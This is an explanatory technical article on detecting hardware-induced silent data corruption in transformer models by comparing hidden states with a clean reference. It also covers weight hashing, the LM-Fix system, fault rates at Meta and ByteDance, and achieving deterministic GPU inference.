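# Detecting Hardware Corruption in a Neural Network by Comparing Its Hidden States with a Clean Copy

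## How hardware faults corrupt a neural network

A neural network consists of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Hardware faults can corrupt both. A memory chip can return a different weight from the one a program stored, and a processor can return the wrong product of two correct numbers. Engineers call these errors silent data corruption when they occur without an error signal. The program keeps running, and the network's answers may be badly wrong, slightly worse or unchanged.

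One way to find such a fault is to run the suspect network alongside a clean copy and look for the first place where their internal values differ. Most recent work on the problem concerns large language models, because companies train and run them on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) at once, and rare faults occur regularly at that scale. Nearly all of these models are transformers, so the search covers the parts of a transformer.

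### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, often a few dozen. The vector that represents one token between two blocks is a hidden state. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, a method for locating corrupted weights, write the work of block i as

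> hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + ATTNᵢ(hᵢ) + MLPᵢ(hᵢ + ATTNᵢ(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the hidden state that enters the block and hᵢ₊₁ is the one that leaves it. ATTN is the attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP is the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The equation leaves out normalization, which rescales the numbers around these parts in real models. Internal activations are all the intermediate results inside the block, including the outputs of the two parts.

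The plus signs matter for finding faults. Each block adds something to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so an error that enters at one block travels on to all the later ones, unless later operations happen to shrink or cancel it, which is known as masking. Suppose a fault puts the attention output off by e, and write u for the correct sum hᵢ + ATTNᵢ(hᵢ). The block's output is then off by

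> e + MLPᵢ(u + e) − MLPᵢ(u)

which is the original error plus whatever the feed-forward part makes of it. The hidden states before block i are still correct. After it, attention can also carry the error from one token to the tokens that follow.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss measures how good those probabilities were. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. People usually report the average loss over a whole text.

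### Wrong weights and wrong arithmetic

A weight fault corrupts a stored parameter and lasts until someone restores it. Most of the computation in a block is matrix multiplication, where each output number is a weighted sum, yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ. If wⱼₖ is off by δ, then yⱼ is off by δ·xₖ for every token of every input. The same fault can therefore ruin the answer to one question and have little or no effect on another for which xₖ is zero or close to it.

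A compute fault occurs when the arithmetic hardware produces a wrong result from correct weights and inputs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one of these faults to a matrix multiplication on a GPU at ByteDance. They ran the same multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity. Fixing a fault like this requires a different GPU, because the weights are already correct and reloading them would not help.

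A compute fault during training can leave behind a model that is wrong even on healthy hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Rochester, NVIDIA and Duke University that simulates GPU defects, points out that a wrong activation is used once and discarded, while an error in a weight gradient (the correction that training computes for each weight) goes straight into the parameters.

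### What one flipped bit does to a number

How much damage a bit flip does depends on the number format and on the position of the bit. The simplest case is an 8-bit integer, a format that engineers use to compress weights. Seven of its bits count 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit counts −128. The number 5 is 4 + 1:

> 00000101 = 4 + 1 = 5
>
> **1**0000101 = −128 + 4 + 1 = −123

The error is large, but it has a ceiling. No single flip can move an 8-bit integer by more than 128 steps. (The model multiplies these integers by a shared scale factor to recover the actual weights, and a flip in the scale factor is another matter, because it changes a whole group of weights at once.)

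Training more often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits E that set the size of the number, and seven mantissa bits M that set its finer digits:

> value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

To store 0.5, the exponent bits hold 126 and the mantissa bits hold 0, since 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit adds 1 to M:

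> 0 01111110 0000000 = 2^(−1) = 0.5
>
> 0 **1**1111110 0000000 = 2^(254 − 127) = 2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸
>
> 0 01111110 000000**1** = 2^(−1) × (1 + 1/128) ≈ 0.504

The first flip takes the number close to the largest value that the format can hold, and doubling it gives infinity. Weights are especially exposed because the top exponent bit is 0 in every number with a magnitude below 2, and most weights are far smaller than that. For larger numbers, the same flip shrinks the value to almost zero. The second flip changes the number by less than 1%, and flipping any one of the seven mantissa bits changes it by at most half.

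A fault that changes values only slightly is hard to notice from the network's output because the results still look like ordinary numbers. Huge values soon produce infinities or "not a number" (NaN) results, which software can catch.

Real compute faults are also more complicated than a single flipped bit. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. In one example, a stuck bit in a tensor core, the unit that multiplies matrices, corrupted 3-by-3 patches of the result, with the same bit wrong in every entry. In another, a cache fault corrupted a whole row of a matrix. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and closely tested three of them on 32-bit matrix multiplication. One GPU's results were off by thousands, while another's were never off by more than about a thousandth.

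### Where the faults come from

Some faults are transient, meaning they happen once on otherwise sound hardware, and they usually flip a single bit. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) list high-energy particles and fluctuations in voltage or temperature as the causes. They are mainly concerned about computing in satellites, where radiation is strong.

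Permanent faults are physical defects in the chip. Tyagi and colleagues attribute them to manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. In the simplest case, a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1 regardless of the input. Other defects only slow a signal down, so the chip stores the wrong value only when the signal arrives too late for the clock cycle. These faults are intermittent because the defect, though always present, causes errors only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads.

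Intermittent faults are confusing to diagnose. Zheng and colleagues describe a training job that engineers restarted repeatedly from the same saved state. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in the fifth and sixth, but at different steps. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU already known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They also rebooted a GPU with a memory fault. It then passed every test, but the same fault returned a month later.

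In data centers, lasting defects seem to matter much more than stray particles. Every corruption that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same device. Meta (2025) reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. It doesn't give a time period for either figure.

It is less clear how much of this is due to ageing. In the ByteDance cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, testing before deployment caught only 25% of the faults, while 40% were first detected after about a year of use. They conclude that the chips wear out, and report that a defective GPU's error rate usually climbs once errors begin. But many of the defects show only with particular operations and input values, so some could have been present for months before a computation exposed them.

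People can also cause faults on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. An attacker who knows the model can choose the most harmful bits. Karamat and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that flipped 13 bits and cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, from 69.8% to 0.1%. Another attack, which made its changes in software, cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of the language model Llama 3 8B from 67.3% to zero with three flips. So the limit on how much a flip can change an 8-bit integer gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the bits. These are worst cases, and a random flip among billions of weights will usually do far less damage.

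The standard defence against memory errors is an error-correcting code (ECC). When a chip writes data to memory, it computes a few check bits from the data and stores them too. When it reads the data back, it checks whether the two still match, and it can usually repair a single flipped bit. ECC therefore protects data only while it is in memory. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong product, the chip computes the check bits from that wrong product, so they match when it is read back and ECC doesn't detect the error.

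In measurements from ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent corruption, and the defective GPUs had the same clock speeds, temperatures and status registers as healthy ones. They also say that memory was not the source of corruption in their cases, because ECC protected it. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, did find corruption in memory. A GPU saved a 32-bit intermediate value and later read it back with one bit changed, and ECC reported no error. Weights can therefore be corrupted even in protected memory, even if faulty arithmetic is the more common problem on GPUs with ECC.

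### How often it happens

Papers most often cite a count from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which the company described in 2024. The job ran on 16,384 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of those stops to silent corruption. That works out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, excluding any corruption that did not stop the job. The same paper cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

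Lei and colleagues provide the best figure for 2026 because their system checked computations directly while ByteDance's training jobs ran. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which fits Google's estimate well. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, since the system checked only a sample of some operations and did not check others at all, and one more faulty GPU was found by other means. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as the operators removed faulty GPUs.

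Meta's more recent *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions from "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption" in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. The share is higher than the earlier six in 419, but the two are hard to compare because the newer category also includes NaN errors. ByteDance reports about 6,000 "implicit" failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, but this is not a count of silent corruption, since the category covers slowdowns and other trouble without an explicit error message.

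### The idea of the comparison

This method runs the same input through two copies of a network that should have the same weights, one suspect and one known to be good. If the hardware is healthy and the software performs every operation in the same order, both copies produce the same numbers throughout. The method compares their hidden states after every block, starting with the first. As long as the hidden states agree, no fault has changed them on this input. If they disagree by more than rounding can explain, the fault lies in the computation between the last point of agreement and the first such disagreement. Later disagreements may only be consequences of that fault. Karamat and colleagues use this method to find corrupted weights. When the weights are known to be identical, the same comparison tests the hardware. Ma and colleagues used it to study defective machines from a cloud provider,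 and Zheng and colleagues use it to find faulty GPUs at ByteDance.

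## Choosing a reference and checking that it is clean

The reference, meaning the clean side of the comparison, can take four forms, and each exposes different faults.

The simplest reference is a verified copy of the weights from a trusted source, or a short fingerprint of that copy. An engineer can check the suspect model's weights against it without running either model.

The reference can be a healthy machine that runs the same weights on the same inputs. Ma and colleagues paired each of their 15 defective machines with a healthy one this way. They confirmed that all their healthy machines gave identical results for the same computation, so any difference within a pair had to come from the defective machine.

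Stored results can replace a running reference. A tester runs fixed inputs through a clean model once, saves the outputs or some internal activations, and later checks whether the suspect model reproduces them. The cloud provider in the same study tests newly installed machines this way, by having each one do a small training run and comparing the results with values computed in advance.

A large training job runs many copies of one model, called replicas, which can also be compared with each other. Nobody knows in advance which replicas are clean, but if one differs from all the others, it is probably the faulty one.

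| Reference | Weight faults | Compute faults |
|---|---|---|
| Verified copy of the weights | Yes, any changed weight | No |
| Second healthy machine with the same weights | Only if it loaded them from a clean source | Yes, if the fault occurs during the run |
| Stored results for fixed test inputs | Yes, if the test inputs expose the changed weight | Yes, if the fault occurs during the test |
| Peer copies that vote | Yes, if most copies are clean | Yes, if most machines are healthy and the fault occurs during the run |

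The timing conditions matter a lot. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs. Some GPUs went wrong in every replay, and others in as few as one in 100 million. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

### Why not just hash the weights?

If clean weights exist, an engineer can check the suspect's weights for corruption without comparing hidden states. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of bits called a digest. The engineer can hash the clean weights once, store the digest, and later hash the suspect's weights to see whether the two digests match. With SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256 bits, the chance that randomly corrupted weights give the original digest is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The check needs no second model or test inputs, and it detects bit flips too small to affect any output.

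Separate digests for each weight matrix also show which matrices are damaged. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, keeps a 4-byte digest of every weight matrix. It uses the digests to detect an attack and to confirm that the repair restored the original weights.

Checks that need less computation are less reliable. The simplest one adds up a group of weights and stores the total. If one flip turns 5 into −123 and another turns −100 into 28, the two errors cancel and the total stays the same. *RADAR* (2021) makes this harder to exploit by mixing weights from different places in each group and using a secret key to decide which ones to negate before adding. But *Rotated Robustness* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows the whole scheme can still get past it with two flips. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, those two flips raised perplexity (the exponential of the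 average loss) from about 6 to more than 400,000. A full cryptographic hash is therefore the better choice when attacks are a concern.

Hashing has to read every weight, which sounds expensive for a large model. Karamat and colleagues tested their comparison method on Llama 3.2 3B, whose 8-bit weights take up about 3.2 GB. Their GPU, an RTX 6000 Ada, can read its memory at 960 GB per second:

> 3.2 GB ÷ 960 GB/s ≈ 0.0033 s

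Reading all the weights would therefore take about 3 milliseconds. This time is calculated, not measured, and it is a lower limit because the GPU must also compute the hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The paper's fastest GPU method was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. Even a 269-fold speedup would only reduce the 26 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. Reading the model's 8.6 GB on the GPU used in the paper should take only about 11 milliseconds, so most of the time goes into the hash arithmetic.

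Older hardware can be much slower. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which demonstrates a Rowhammer attack on a desktop Intel processor with built-in graphics, also tests a SHA-256 check as a defence. Hashing 24.3 MiB of weights took 206 milliseconds. At that speed, 3.2 GB would take nearly half a minute. That delay may be acceptable once, when the model loads, but not before every answer.

Comparing hidden states still requires reading the model's weights. A forward pass, which is one run of the model on an input, reads nearly the same bytes as hashing the weights does. The comparison needs two forward passes, one on the clean copy and one on the copy being tested, unless someone has stored the clean copy's hidden states.

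How often the check runs matters more than how long a single check takes. *Rotated Robustness* reports timings for a RADAR-style checksum that an H200 GPU computed over the weights each time it used them. When the model processed prompts of 2,048 tokens, the checksum added only 2% to 5% to the running time, because the GPU was mostly busy with arithmetic. Generating a single token requires reading the same weights but much less arithmetic. During generation, the checksum added no measurable time on the smallest of four models but 131% on the largest. Running the check every few minutes would avoid nearly all of this added time.

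### The case for comparing activations

Karamat and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that storage and networks make it slow to move or restore a large model, and that checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights, may be split into pieces or damaged themselves. Their method therefore uses hidden states to narrow the search to one part of the model before it compares any weights.

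The first reply is a weak argument against hashing. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so hashing can detect the fault without moving a checkpoint. Only the repair needs clean weights, and only for the matrices whose digests differ. Comparing hidden states, however, requires a complete clean model to produce the reference states. Loading that model involves the same slow transfer, unless a clean copy is already running or the reference states are already stored.

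Karamat and colleagues also count comparisons for a model with 16 blocks, seven weight matrices per block and 16,777,216 weights per matrix. Checking every weight against a clean copy takes 1.88 billion comparisons. Their method takes 16,777,237, nearly all of them in the one matrix that it finally checks weight by weight. The count leaves out the forward passes and treats the hashing of a whole matrix as one operation. By the same accounting, stored digests would require 16 × 7 = 112 digest comparisons and then the same search through one matrix:

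> 112 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,328

The difference is negligible. The saving comes from narrowing the search to one matrix, which digests can also do. Their own method uses hashes in its last stage.

A hash is useful only if the two copies should be identical byte for byte. If the only clean copy is compressed or uses another number format, every digest will differ, but its hidden states may still be close enough to the correct ones to show where the suspect copy goes wrong. But a damaged reference produces wrong hidden states too, so without a trusted digest, an engineer may not be able to tell which copy is corrupted.

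The strongest reason to compare activations is that a hash of the weights can't detect compute faults. It also can't detect errors in other data in memory, such as the attention keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tests separate checksums for these keys and values. These checksums miss bits that flip in the short time between the check and the GPU reading the data, as does any hash of the weights.

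In training, hashing can reveal compute faults indirectly. Each replica processes different text, then all of them average their gradients and apply the same update, so their weights should stay identical down to the last bit. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly hashing the weights of replicas and comparing the digests, which exposed a machine whose faulty arithmetic had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. The checks also exposed software bugs, including one in the checkpoint-saving code that left one replica with 64-bit optimizer settings while the others used 32-bit ones. A mismatch between replicas therefore doesn't prove that the hardware is at fault.

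It makes sense to hash the weights first. If the digest is wrong, and still wrong when the engineer repeats the hash, the weights are corrupted. If it matches but the activations differ from those of a healthy machine by more than rounding can explain, the likely cause is faulty arithmetic or corruption in some other part of memory. The comparison should run on working hardware. Ma and colleagues always computed it on the healthy machine, so that the defect they were studying could not corrupt the result.

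### Stored results in practice: LM-Fix

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete system based on stored results. Before deployment, the clean model reads a fixed sequence of tokens, called the test vector, and generates one token. LM-Fix records the tensor (the array of numbers) that the last layer outputs just before the model picks that token. After the deployed model has generated an answer for a user, but before the answer is sent, the model processes the test vector again. LM-Fix treats any difference from the stored tensor as a fault, so it requires healthy hardware to reproduce the tensor bit for bit.

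The paper reports that detection uses less than 1 KB of memory. The system therefore probably keeps only a digest or a small part of the tensor, because one hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes 8 KB.

When the check fails, LM-Fix first clears the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, and repeats the check. If the mismatch remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference for that layer. The positions of the wrong outputs show which columns of the weight matrix may be corrupted. The system then rotates the matrix by 90 degrees and repeats the test to find which rows may be corrupted. The corrupted weights must lie where these rows and columns cross.

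LM-Fix can then calculate the original weights instead of reloading them. Suppose that n weights feeding one output may be wrong. For test vector t, let yₜ be the stored correct output and y′ₜ the output that the corrupted layer now gives. Their difference depends only on the errors in those n weights:

> yₜ − y′ₜ = Σₖ (wₖ − w′ₖ) xₜₖ

Here wₖ is an original weight, w′ₖ its corrupted value and xₜₖ the matching entry of the test vector. With n suitable test vectors there are n equations for n unknowns, so the system can solve for the original weights. The system treats the bits of each weight as an integer, which avoids rounding errors. The method can repair up to 50 weights per layer, and Tahmasivand and colleagues report that it is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. The repair data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model.

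To measure detection, they flipped single random bits in the weights of ten models, with 500,000 trials per model. The results depended heavily on the length of the test vector, as these four models show:

| Model and number format | Detected with 1 token | Detected with 200 tokens | Detected with 1,000 tokens | Added time with 200 tokens | Added time with 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
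| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integer | 34.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating point | 8.05% | 97.1% | 99.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 18.9% | 93.6% | 98.1% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, 16-bit floating point | 24.3% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

More tokens provide more chances for the corrupted weight to multiply a number large enough to matter, and attention can carry the resulting error to the last token. With 200 tokens, detection ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models. Five of the ten fell below 94%, the minimum claimed in the abstract. At this length, the test added between 1.0% and 7.7% to the time taken for answers of up to 200 tokens. The percentage would be higher for very short answers, since the test takes equally long whatever the user asks.

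Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of the weights and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Tahmasivand and colleagues call them "Silent Safe Bit-Flips". This is reassuring if you care only about the model's answers, but a hash would have caught those flips too. LM-Fix also detected every instance of two published attacks that flip between 5 and 25 chosen bits to disable a model's safety training.

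Karamat and colleagues object that a single fixed test vector may leave some weights unused, and that an attacker who knows the vector could choose flips it doesn't reveal. An older method, *VerIDeep* (2018), may partly address these problems. It also stores correct outputs, but it searches for inputs whose outputs are as sensitive as possible to changes in the weights. These inputs exposed changes that ordinary ones missed.

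There is less evidence on compute faults. Tahmasivand and colleagues say that LM-Fix also handles errors in caches and arithmetic, but their experiments flipped bits only in weights. The test would probably catch a lasting defect that affects every multiplication. A defect that appears once in a million runs, or only for numbers that the test vector never produces, could corrupt a user's answer without changing the test result.

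### When the reference is wrong

A reference can mislead in both directions. It can make a healthy model look faulty, or agree with a corrupted one.

It is easy to use the wrong version of the model as the reference by mistake. Quantization, which stores weights in a smaller number format, rounds almost all of them, so two versions with different quantization can disagree from the first block onwards. Differences from a fine-tuned version, which has had further training for a particular purpose, can be easier to mistake for corruption because the training may have changed only a few layers. An engineer can check by counting the changed weights in each matrix that doesn't match. A random bit flip changes one weight, while fine-tuning usually changes a large share of the matrix. An even better check is to compare against a digest of the exact version from its publisher, computed after quantization.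 Gan and Ghodsi use digital signatures so that users can verify who issued a digest.

A checkpoint may also date from after the corruption. Its digest will still match, because the digest was computed from weights that were already wrong. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault visibly disturbs the loss only once in 10,000 training steps, engineers will have saved ten or more corrupted checkpoints by the time they notice. To check a checkpoint, they can repeat the training from an earlier one on healthy machines and see whether they get the same weights. This takes as much computing as the original steps did. A match shows only that the steps between the two checkpoints were clean, since the earlier checkpoint could have been corrupted as well.

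Running both copies on the same faulty machine can hide a compute fault. If a circuit is stuck, both copies get the same wrong answer and the difference between them is zero. An intermittent defect might affect only one of the runs, which would look like a weight fault in that copy. To tell these faults apart, the engineer can run the copies on two machines and then swap them. The hardware is at fault if the errors stay with the machine, and the weights are at fault if the errors move with them. If the fault is rare, the engineer may need to repeat both arrangements many times.

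Finally, two copies on separate machines can have the same fault, though this is unlikely to happen by chance. If one device in a thousand is defective, as Meta's figure suggests, and the defects are independent, both devices will be defective in about one random pair in a million. Even then, they would have to make the same error at the same point. Zheng and colleagues rely on this kind of independence when they let replicas vote. They acknowledge that voting fails if every replica is corrupted in the same way, in which case they use machines already known to be good and the manufacturer's diagnostic tools.

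Copying makes shared faults much more likely. When Laguna's training restarts, one replica loads the checkpoint from storage and sends the weights to all the others, so an error in that first load could reach every replica. To catch it, an engineer should compare at least one replica with a digest from before the copying. Averaging gradients has a similar effect. If one GPU computes a wrong gradient that goes into the average, all replicas make the same bad update and their digests still match. To catch this error, a healthy machine has to recompute that gradient from the same text before the averaging.

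## Making two healthy runs agree

A difference between two runs points to a fault only if healthy hardware would have given the same numbers, or if the engineer knows how far apart healthy runs normally are. Even with the same weights and input, two healthy runs often disagree slightly. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from an AI company, gives an example with three numbers:

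> (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
>
> 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so rounding discards it. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. The effect is usually much smaller, but a language model adds thousands of products to compute each output of a matrix multiplication. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

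The disagreement between two healthy runs is called the noise floor. An engineer can either remove it by forcing both runs to add numbers in the same order, or measure it and look for larger differences.

### What changes the order

A GPU performs each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with a small program called a kernel. Many kernels split a long sum among the GPU's cores and then combine the partial sums. Some use atomic additions, which let each core add its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on which cores finish first, so the result can change from run to run.

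A language model's forward pass normally uses no atomic additions, according to Thinking Machines Lab, although they are a popular explanation for why models give varying answers. If a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, it gets the same bits every time. During training, however, the attention kernels that compute gradients often do use atomic additions.

Two healthy forward passes on the same input usually differ because their batch sizes differ. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches, so a user's result depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his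 birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The choice of kernel can also differ between machines. Some software times several versions of a kernel on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of GPU, and it selected the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the selected version changed for one of the nine sizes. Two healthy machines of the same type can therefore produce different results because the search selected different kernels on each.

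Large models add another complication, since tensor parallelism splits their weight matrices across several GPUs. For some matrices, each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their parts. With C GPUs, the product of the inputs X and the weights W is

> XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

One GPU might add four numbers as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs would add them as (a + b) + (c + d). In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, all with the same random seed. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, all 12 combinations gave different answers.

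The network layout also affects the order in which the GPUs combine their parts. In a ring, each GPU adds its part and passes the total to its neighbour. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that a ring adds these parts in different orders for different tokens, depending on each token's position in the batch. A tree-shaped exchange with fixed settings avoids this.

Some differences come from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues found that test runs on either side of midnight received different prompts, because the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs that otherwise agreed, so the researchers kept the date constant in their reported experiments.

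Both copies should also read the same prepared text instead of generating their own. Once one generated token differs, the copies are processing different inputs, so their hidden states are no longer comparable. Gond and colleagues found that after the first differing token, most pairs of answers shared almost no further stretches of text.

### Removing the differences

If two healthy runs perform every operation in the same order, their hidden states match exactly. The engineer can then compare the states bit by bit, and a difference in even one bit is evidence of a fault or a mistake in the setup.

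Two healthy runs are easiest to match when the engineer controls both. They should use the same GPU model, software, kernels, batch and arrangement of GPUs. A forward pass normally repeats exactly under these conditions, so the engineer needs to do little else. A different batch size would change the result, but this doesn't cause a mismatch because both runs use the same one.

Training needs more settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, made two training runs of Qwen3-8B produce identical curves. They switched to an older attention kernel that can compute gradients without random variation, fixed the communication method to a ring, and set PyTorch, the underlying library, to use only deterministic operations. A ring is acceptable here because both runs put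 every token in the same position. Deterministic training can add very little time. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues measured a change of no more than 0.01% in the time per training step.

Reproducing a run from a live server takes more computing time because the batch changes constantly. One solution is batch-invariant kernels, which add up each token's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab used these kernels to generate 1,000 answers to a prompt about Feynman, and all of them were identical. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, the kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34% in SGLang's deterministic mode, but still recommends the mode mainly for debugging.

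Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up the fastest ways to split a sum. On one matrix size from Llama 3.1 8B, Gond and colleagues found the batch-invariant kernel 63% slower than NVIDIA's standard one. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a performance loss of only about 20% for its matrix kernel, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the matrix size and GPU. The slower kernels also delay every request in the batch. In one test, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second normally, but 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

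A solution that adds less latency is to keep the fast kernels and fix the shape of the batch. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding batches to a repeatable size. It relies on many kernels being position-invariant, which means that at a fixed batch size, a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch and whatever the other requests contain. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape and reports 5.4% to 6.9% more latency, while the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, more than doubled latency.

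Gond and colleagues have the server generate tokens with its normal kernels and then replay them in groups of a fixed size. If the replay produces a different token, the server keeps that token and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second. An engineer looking for a hardware fault could use only the replay, by recording the tokens of a live request and running them at a fixed batch size on both machines. This would not slow the live server much, but it would miss a rare fault that occurred only in the original run.

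### Gaps in the deterministic modes

A setting called "deterministic" does not guarantee identical bits. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested such settings in vLLM and SGLang on one H200 GPU. They varied the batch, how the server split long prompts into chunks, and its reuse of stored attention keys and values. They also compared generating text token by token with processing the same text all at once. Each check compared all the logits, bit for bit.

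On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also matched in all of them with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generating text and processing it all at once. On Gemma 3 4B, both modes had mismatches in every kind of test, and vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons when the chunk size changed. One cause was an attention kernel that switched versions depending on the length of the longest sequence in the batch.

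Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, Vosti, and used automated proof tools to check that neither its scheduling nor its kernels could change the order of operations. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee holds for one GPU with a fixed compiler and fixed kernels, and does not extend to other hardware.

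Before blaming a suspect machine, an engineer should check that two healthy machines match in the exact setup of the test. The usual test for a new kernel, numerical agreement with a reference, is not enough. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) notes that a kernel can pass it and still give different bits when the batch changes.

Repeatable results can also be wrong. A stuck circuit can produce the same error on every run, and Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of an engine that is perfectly deterministic because it always returns zeros.

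Two healthy runs are harder to match when the reference uses a different number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of settings and found that batch-invariant kernels only reduced the average number of different answers from 12 to about 8. Their own kernels add partial sums in a fixed binary tree, both within each GPU and between GPUs, so the order stays the same however many GPUs share the work. With these kernels, all 12 combinations gave the same answer, but inference took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference.

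### When the chips are different

Two types of GPU can disagree even when they run the same kernel. Most matrix multiplication takes place in tensor cores, whose internal rounding varies between generations. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) documents the differences in nine GPUs from 2017 to 2024. The choice of instruction can also change the result on a single chip. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, one instruction for 8-bit floating-point numbers uses the 16-bit tensor cores, while another uses native 8-bit ones.

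Cooper and colleagues tested three models on three types of GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. In ordinary bfloat16 inference, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. To prevent this, they wrote kernels that avoid tensor cores and use the GPU's general arithmetic units, whose rounding follows a published standard. These kernels add numbers in an order that depends only on the matrix size. Their outputs were identical on all three GPUs in all seven test cases.

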